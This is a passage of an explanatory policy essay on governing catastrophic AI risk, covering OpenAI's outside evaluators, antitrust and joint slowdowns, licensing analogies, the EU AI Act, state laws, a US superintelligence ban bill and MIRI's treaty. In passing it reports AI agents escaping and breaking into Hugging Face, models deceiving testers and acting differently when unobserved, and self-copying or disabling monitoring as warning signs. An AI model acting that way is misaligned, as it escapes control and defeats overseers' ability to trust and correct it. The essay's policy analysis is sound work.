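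Critics say this is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with an employee the company has not approved. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the July breach until the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case, though its publisher is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the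 relationships.

The restrictions matter because employees often know which tests a company skipped. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is worth having, since no law forced OpenAI to start it, but that it falls short of the September pledge.

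Even an evaluator with full access can only warn, and the company still decides whether to launch. Published warnings could strengthen insurance and liability, since an insurer could use them to set a premium and a court could treat a company that ignored one as negligent. But this also gives companies a reason to limit evaluators' access.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Amodei's second step, coordination between companies, could break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output or innovation. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, even though the engineers argued that price competition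 would lead to dangerous buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety, which OpenAI had been doing with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

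Whether competition law is an obstacle depends on what the companies want to do together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* separates exchanging technical warnings from coordinating when to release models or how fast to improve them. American authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law, and the same reasoning should cover a newly discovered fault in an AI model. Each company may also slow its own work, but an agreement by several companies to slow down together is much riskier, and a private plaintiff could sue even if the government did not. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* reports a lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress.

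Most of the competition experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. Many would welcome official guidance instead. In July 2026, the Justice Department relaunched a scheme that lets companies ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan. But only four weeks later, the department withdrew an answer it had given in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026). Such answers also do not prevent private lawsuits.

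Competition law therefore permits much of the sharing that would weaken the unilateralist's curse, including honest exchange of test results about dangerous faults. But it makes companies wary of making a binding promise to wait if the others do, which they would need to escape a race. A legal limit on all developers would avoid this difficulty, because companies can obey the law without an agreement among themselves. It would also apply to the one company that had wrongly concluded its system was safe.

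## What must public authorities do differently, and what have they done?

Only a government can hold every developer in a country to the same limit. The weaknesses of the familiar tools suggest five things that such a limit would have to do:

1. An authority decides before the launch, because nobody can learn from a final mistake.
2. The developer has to show that its system is safe enough, because it knows most about the system and could otherwise profit from not looking for faults.
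3. Oversight starts while the company is still building and testing, because a system can escape before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.
4. The company must stop at danger signs that the authority has set in advance, because a company in a race can always find a reason to carry on.
5. The rules reach across borders, because one careless developer anywhere may be enough.

Many governments doubt that AI needs rules of its own. According to Forkast, in September 2026 every member of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulators for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Other industries are already subject to all five requirements, which supports his point. But their regulators had decades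 to learn what makes a drug or reactor dangerous, and AI models, unlike drugs and reactors, can be copied in minutes.

### Approval and proof of safety

In the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for human trials before it tests a new drug on people. The agency then has 30 days to block the trials. If it doesn't, the company normally tests the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and then a larger group, often thousands, before it applies for approval to sell it. More people take the drug only after a smaller group has taken it without unacceptable harm.

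An AI regulator could copy these stages. A company might use a new model inside one building, then offer it to a hundred customers, then to everyone. This would catch many ordinary faults, such as bad medical advice, but it would help much less with a system that could escape, because even the first stage would be dangerous. Unlike a drug, a model also keeps changing after approval, as developers update it and users connect it to new tools. Pharmacists can take a harmful drug off the shelf, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

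To get a licence to run a nuclear reactor, a company must show the regulator what would happen if a cooling pipe broke or the power failed. Engineers estimate the chance of such accidents by combining the failure rates of the parts. If a main pump breaks down once in 100 years and each of two backups fails to start one time in 100, the chance of losing all three is one in a million per year. That holds only if the failures are independent, which they were not at Fukushima in 2011, when a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators.

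AI developers have no comparable failure rates. They can count how often a model deceived its testers, but not how often it will deceive people when it detects that it isn't being tested. A legal duty to prove safety could therefore become a ban if officials insisted on a calculation like the reactor's, or a formality if they accepted the company's opinion. For weaker models, a workable middle course is for the company to show that its model can't do serious harm, for example by letting skilled outsiders try for weeks to make it copy itself or help design a pathogen. Once a model has such abilities, the company has to show that its safeguards will hold, and nobody yet knows how to do that with much confidence.

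Strict licensing can also lead to deaths. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Safety rules were only one reason, along with high building costs and slow growth in demand for electricity. Coal plants supplied some of the power that reactors might have, and their smoke killed people every year. An AI regulator that refused every application would likewise be responsible for blocking medicines that AI could have helped develop.

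### Oversight during development

The American nuclear regulator also keeps its own inspectors at every power station. They have desks there, walk around without an appointment and can look at any repair. METR's staff at Anthropic have similar access, but Anthropic invited them and could withdraw the invitation. A law could put inspectors in every frontier laboratory whether or not the company agreed.

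The inspectors would have a harder job than those at a power station, who can tell whether a valve is sound. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, admits in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". The state would also compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Giving more people access to a model's weights would also increase the risk of a leak.

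Medicine offers the best model for a duty to stop. In large drug trials, a committee independent of the company reviews the results as they come in, under rules everyone accepted at the start. In 1989 such a committee stopped an American trial's tests of two heart-rhythm drugs because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. Doctors had been prescribing both drugs widely and expected them to save lives, so without the committee they would have had good reason to continue.

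A regulator could write similar rules for AI. Some danger signs are easy to recognize, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer or switching off its monitoring. Other signs are too common to be useful. Existing models sometimes mislead people in tests, so stopping work at any sign of deception would stop nearly all of it. The trial committee also had deaths to count and a comparison group, while an AI regulator would be looking for signs of a harm that had not happened yet. If the company alone ran the tests, it could avoid stopping by testing badly, so this duty depends on the inspectors.

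### Rules that cross borders

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency and accept inspections. Inspectors weigh the material, seal containers and install cameras, aiming to notice if as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing. The agency can report a violation but cannot force a country to stop. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on a bomb, partly at sites it had never declared. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

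Model weights are harder to control than plutonium, because a thief can copy them onto a disk and leave the original in place. Specialized chips are a closer parallel to plutonium, because training the largest models takes many thousands of them, only a handful of companies can make them, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But inspectors can count chips without knowing whether they are being used to forecast the weather or train a forbidden model. Smuggling is also a problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, helped to supply restricted Nvidia chips to China.

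The nuclear treaty also largely exempts the five countries that already had the bomb in 1967. An AI treaty would instead have to bind the United States and China first, since they are building the most capable systems.

### What the laws require

In 2022, the year Livermore found no agency in charge of advanced AI, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which is narrower than Ord's definition. It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess such risks over the next 30 years and to plan for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, but it gave no agency new power to restrict any of the risks. RAND, a research institute, published the assessment in October 2024. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate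 change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and RAND concluded that AI could make several of the others worse.

The measures that deal with AI directly cover the five points very unevenly. The last row of the table describes a bill, not a law.

| Measure | Approval before launch | Proof of safety | Oversight during development | Duty to stop | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Partly, for models meant for the European market | Commission can order restriction or withdrawal | Any company offering a model in the EU |
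| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | Developer publishes its own safety plan | Some reporting on risks from internal use | Only what the company's plan promises | State law |
| US executive orders and White House accord | No, only voluntary sharing | Voluntary audits | No binding rule | No binding rule | American companies |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | No | No | Talks between two governments |
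| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Developer must satisfy a new department | Yes, starting with a plan | Yes, at listed danger signs | United States, with a duty to seek treaties |

The EU's law is the strongest in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

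But developers don't need permission to launch a model, and the Commission usually acts only once it is on the market. A voluntary code goes further by asking companies to set their own limits on risk in advance and not to proceed if a model exceeds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. The law may also not cover models that a company keeps for its own research, although an AI that helps to build its successor would first appear among them.

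California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and most of its duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is little for a company worth a trillion dollars. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

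Other states are following, including Illinois with SB 315. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

These state laws mostly provide information to the public. Disclosure helps courts and insurers and makes a company's promises enforceable once they are in its plan, but it does not stop a company that honestly publishes a weak plan.

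The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, but includes some national security measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on internal and external auditors and carries no penalties. Yet the same administration had already made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. So the government sometimes requires something like prior approval, but without a published standard or a hearing, which is bad for both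 the companies and anyone who wants to check its decisions.

The United States and China have made a little progress. After President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This seems similar to the nuclear hotline of 1963, which was useful but didn't limit any weapons. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

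### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 and 24 September 2026. It is the only measure in the table meant to make all five changes. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause lesser systems.

According to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026), the ban covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early summary by the sponsors Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a broader definition that covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify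 to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this included models already on sale.

Even the narrower definition is hard to enforce by itself. A company discovers what a model can do by building it, and nobody can safely test whether a system can destroy humanity. The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. A stopping rule needs danger signs like these, though deception as a sign has the weakness already described.

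The pause applies to "advanced" systems, which the bill defines as those that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. A company can calculate the total before training starts. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems or deploy unreleased ones. The ban on modification ought to include an exception for repairs, since a company may need to retrain a model to remove a dangerous fault.

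The threshold will also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations now will take about a ninth of that in two years. The bill would therefore have the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust the threshold annually.

The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. From then on, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment. The department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, change it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years,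 and others could be barred from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Prison deals with the judgment-proof problem better than damages do, because a founder cannot pass a prison sentence on to creditors, but it works only if prosecutors catch the violation before the catastrophe.

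Ending the pause in this way is a weakness because the date need not depend on what anyone has learned about safety. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, while one who liked AI could end it in months by filling the department with friends of the industry. A sunset date, after which Congress had to vote again, would at least make someone take responsibility for the decision.

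Some employees of the leading companies support the bill. In the Associated Press article *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted something "more measured".

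The competitive objection to an American pause is that it would let China build superintelligence first. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That is false if nobody can control a superintelligence, because the winner would die with everyone else. A stronger form of the objection is that a Chinese developer would take less care than an American one, so a pause in one country would raise the danger for all. Its strength depends on the size of America's lead. A company a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be first, but a company a month ahead cannot. Roll Call reports that the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on those agreements.

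The loss of benefits is a stronger objection to the ban than to the pause. Casar stresses that the bill leaves most AI alone, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. But the bill would forbid a superintelligence even if its maker could somehow prove it was safe, whereas the FDA approves powerful drugs if the evidence is good. Still, Congress can repeal the law, so it is less final than the permanent worldwide ban that Bostrom's definition might count as a catastrophe.

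### The case for a worldwide halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has studied AI risk since the 2000s, thinks no country can solve the problem alone. It argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue what people want, and that developers create these systems by training them, without understanding what goes on inside. In its view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat any attempt to correct it. MIRI concludes that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, everyone will die, and that the only safe policy is for nobody to build one until the science is far better.

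In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and require monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Members would move any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into facilities that inspectors could monitor. On the assumption used above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because greater efficiency would make the limits on chips easier to evade.

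This treaty would follow the nuclear model with stricter rules, and it answers the competitive objection because rivals would stop together. The restriction on research has no close equivalent in nuclear safeguards, which track material but don't restrict physics publications. Officials would have to decide which mathematics papers were dangerous. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments must be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by force. Doing so in a country that refused to join could lead to war between nuclear powers, the kind of disaster the treaty was meant to prevent.

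For someone who shares MIRI's near-certainty, almost any treaty is better than none. If the risk is 3%, the specialists' median estimate, a halt of a few years might be reasonable, but one that lasted decades and needed the threat of air strikes would be much harder to justify.

Governments show little sign of adopting MIRI's treaty. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Trump told the UN the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He was also using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general.

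### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over in January, when all pending bills, including Sanders's, lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original backers, wants the new Congress to take up a pause and a ban "on day 1".

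She will struggle to find the votes. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so even if every Democrat agrees, they need four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, which means winning over 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans want tighter control. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalization, according to the copy on Congress.wiki.

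Milder proposals have better prospects. Associated Press reported on 4 December that the leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, and that some lawmakers wanted companies to keep a "kill switch". These would give the United States much of the oversight it lacks, though not necessarily a requirement to get approval before launch. Lawmakers had not decided which to include in a final bill. They also disagreed about whether to create a special committee on AI, which some incoming chairs opposed because it would take work from their own committees.

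They had also not decided whether a federal law should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), grew out of work by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who had earlier circulated a broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The FRONTIER Act covers developers who train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its first version would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

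Industry wants one national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, its trade group, claims that overriding the states would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. A single rule is easier to obey, but if Congress gets it wrong, the mistake applies nationwide and could take years to correct. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Fiefia, who objects to a proposal to override the states for that long.

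On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress anyway. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

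## Does talk of extinction divert attention from present harms or serve the industry?

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a picture of a shoplifter. Critics of talk about extinction say that politicians who worry about superintelligence neglect people like him. Some argue that such talk diverts attention, money and legislators' time from discrimination, surveillance, bad working conditions and the power of a few companies. Some also say that AI companies encourage it because it makes their products look powerful and helps them shape the rules. Either charge could be true without the other, since a sincere warning can still distract people and a company can profit from a warning that distracts nobody.

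### The critics' case

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how automated decisions affect people. They take long-term risks seriously but object that many people treat superintelligence as inevitable, so the public gets to discuss only how to make it safe, not whether anyone should build it. They also think that calculations of extinction risk make guesses look like measurements. They argue that because everyone opposes extinction, the concern seems politically neutral, which lets decision makers avoid harder arguments about who gains and who loses from AI. They add that once an analyst multiplies a small probability by countless future lives, the result outweighs anyone's right to fair treatment today.

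That last objection is sound against strong longtermism, but many people fear extinction mainly because it would kill everyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley left future generations out of their calculation and still found that prevention was worth the money. Their argument would not excuse a government that stopped enforcing the law against discrimination.

Other critics use the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding by giving reasons, from strategic action, in which they try to get their way by other means, such as hidden agendas. Someone who sincerely tries to reach an understanding claims that the statement is true, that he means it, and that it is right by the norms that apply. The critics test the "existential threat argument", which says that AI could surpass human intelligence and then cause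 extinction, and conclude that it fails on all three counts:

- *Truth.* Intelligence belongs to living people who share a social world, they argue, so a machine cannot acquire it through more computation.
- *Truthfulness.* Sam Altman warned of extinction while running a company whose mission was to build such AI. The British government gave similar warnings while trying to make the country an "AI superpower".
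- *Rightness.* The argument relies on Western and longtermist values, although AI affects people everywhere, including the low-paid Kenyan workers who labelled data for ChatGPT.

The first of these is the least convincing, because OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face in July regardless of whether they were intelligent in the philosophical sense. The second is a good reason to be suspicious of Altman, but his warnings could be true even if he is insincere, and the critics concede that they cannot know what anyone is thinking. The question of whose values should decide is more serious, and it would remain even if the danger were certain.

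Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined the academic literature behind these fears. They searched two large scholarly databases and kept 81 of the 233 items they found, after removing duplicates and ineligible items. Many papers defined AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable number assumed that it would become conscious or autonomous. Calculations of dates and probabilities were common, but almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, companies and politics on which AI development depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not prioritise such futures.

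These are real faults in the papers, though MIRI's argument for a halt does not require AI to be conscious. The databases also leave out the reports, books and blog posts that make up much of this debate. Bareis and colleagues reasonably treat attention as a limited resource, but they did not measure whether present harms had received less of it.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) criticised both sides as deterministic. They compared a statement by MIRI, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants technology to serve marginalised communities. MIRI expects extinction unless governments stop development, Andreessen expects abundance unless they interfere, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities gain power over it. But all three predictions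 depend on what people choose to do, so "deterministic" seems too strong, and one text can hardly represent a whole movement.

Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to learn from harms that have already happened and improve the ways victims can complain and get redress. That would help people like Williams. They leave open whether smaller failures would give enough warning of a final catastrophe.

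### Does it distract people?

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a report from Britain's House of Lords also warned against distraction but did not rule out catastrophe.

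Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

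This is good evidence that hearing about extinction does not make people stop caring about discrimination. But a reader can worry about both, while a parliamentary committee with time for only one has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result does not show how talk of extinction affects political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes likewise claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

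Talk of extinction may not be a very effective distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to mobilise the public, but they argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to do so for long. They say people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect such a remote event with their own lives. Concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, they argue, and their tests of messages on 1,063 people supported this.

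Many specialists also remain concerned about present harms. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in 2024. When considering risks to democratic societies, 55% of first-round participants were especially concerned about concentrated power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about discrimination. Several said that nearer dangers worried them more than existential ones. However, the panel was small and industry was barely represented.

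### Money and legislators' time

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction charge into steps. For the charge to hold, talk of extinction must make politicians concentrate on future AI, and this must make them neglect present harms. The evidence for these steps is weak. Attention to present harms has persisted, and sometimes grown, alongside discussion of existential risk, which counts against a large diversion. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 increased interest in AI generally, so present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

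Figures on funding have the same weakness. Müller and Spielkamp, citing a 2023 forum post, point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant maker, had given $336 million to AI safety. They give no comparable figure for work on present harms. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, and in October 2025 another group promised $500 million over five years. Even if AI safety received more, that money would not necessarily have gone to fighting discrimination instead. Open Philanthropy also funded malaria prevention and might have spent the money on that.

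The nine "AI Insight Forums" that the US Senate held in late 2023 give a rough measure of how legislators divided their time. Müller and Spielkamp object that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy had placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who led the forums. Yet only one forum was about long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios", while others were about jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

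Critics have a better example in Britain, where the government seems to have moved its attention from present harms to the risks of frontier AI. In September 2023 it quietly disbanded an independent advisory board on AI ethics while it was building up a taskforce on frontier AI. The following month, more than 100 organisations complained that its AI safety summit gave companies too much influence and neglected people whom AI already affected. In February 2025 ministers said that the institute that grew out of the taskforce would not focus on bias. It is less clear whether fear of extinction caused this shift, since ministers also wanted to attract AI companies.

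Most legislatures have added rules on catastrophic risk while keeping rules on present harms. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered uses such as hiring and policing, and the final law kept those rules and added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. In autumn 2025, California passed SB 53, which covers frontier models, and a law on companion chatbots within about two weeks. Congress has passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, but has not yet passed one on frontier models.

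The EU has since treated the two kinds of risk differently. In July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission can already act against a model that poses a systemic risk, but someone unfairly rejected by hiring software must wait for the Act's protection. The critics feared this outcome, but fear of extinction probably did not cause it. Ojanen and colleagues attribute the Commission's proposal to geopolitical competition. The law that postponed the rules also banned some AI-generated sexual images, so the EU has not stopped regulating present harms.

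### Does it serve the companies?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies defend themselves by warning of an enormous future danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only they can control what they have made. Cigarette companies, by contrast, asked for more research when scientists linked smoking to cancer. Kayser-Bril cites a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning of extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States.

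Müller and Spielkamp explain why extinction is a convenient danger for a company to discuss. If AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about them. A discrimination lawsuit, by contrast, could cost the company money next year.

But neither article has evidence comparable to the tobacco industry's internal documents. Kayser-Bril infers a motive from who benefited. He also emphasises that Elon Musk signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development but did not pause his own. Musk had registered his own AI company that month, which is suspicious. But a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, organised the letter, and Altman did not sign it.

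*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. An AI licence costing $10 million a year, for example, would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that brings in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, many people suspected this motive. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

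AI companies have mostly lobbied against strict rules, including rules about catastrophes. *Time* magazine revealed that OpenAI urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers test their largest models and take precautions against mass deaths. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leading companies and spared most start-ups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies' lobbying suggests that they preferred light or voluntary rules to a licensing system that would shut out rivals.

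Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists for a 2024 study of regulatory capture, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The specialists mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, which is close to AlgorithmWatch's complaint. The interviews can't establish how often any of this happens.

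The industry is also divided. Andreessen's manifesto dismisses fears of extinction as an obstacle to progress, so Bareis and colleagues misread him when they suggest that his ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda to Washington. In 2025 his investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to fight strict state AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. It had also supported SB 53, but that law's penalties are low, so Anthropic risked little by supporting it. OpenAI's decision to shelve a planned model is better evidence of sincerity because it required a real sacrifice.

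Warnings about AI are also much older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. MIRI wants to ban what the leading companies are trying to build. All of them may be wrong, but they are not advertising a product. The charge of self-interest is therefore strongest against the remedies companies propose. A legislator can take a warning from Altman or Amodei seriously and still be suspicious of their requests for voluntary rules or an exemption from competition law.

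### Can the two agendas be joined?

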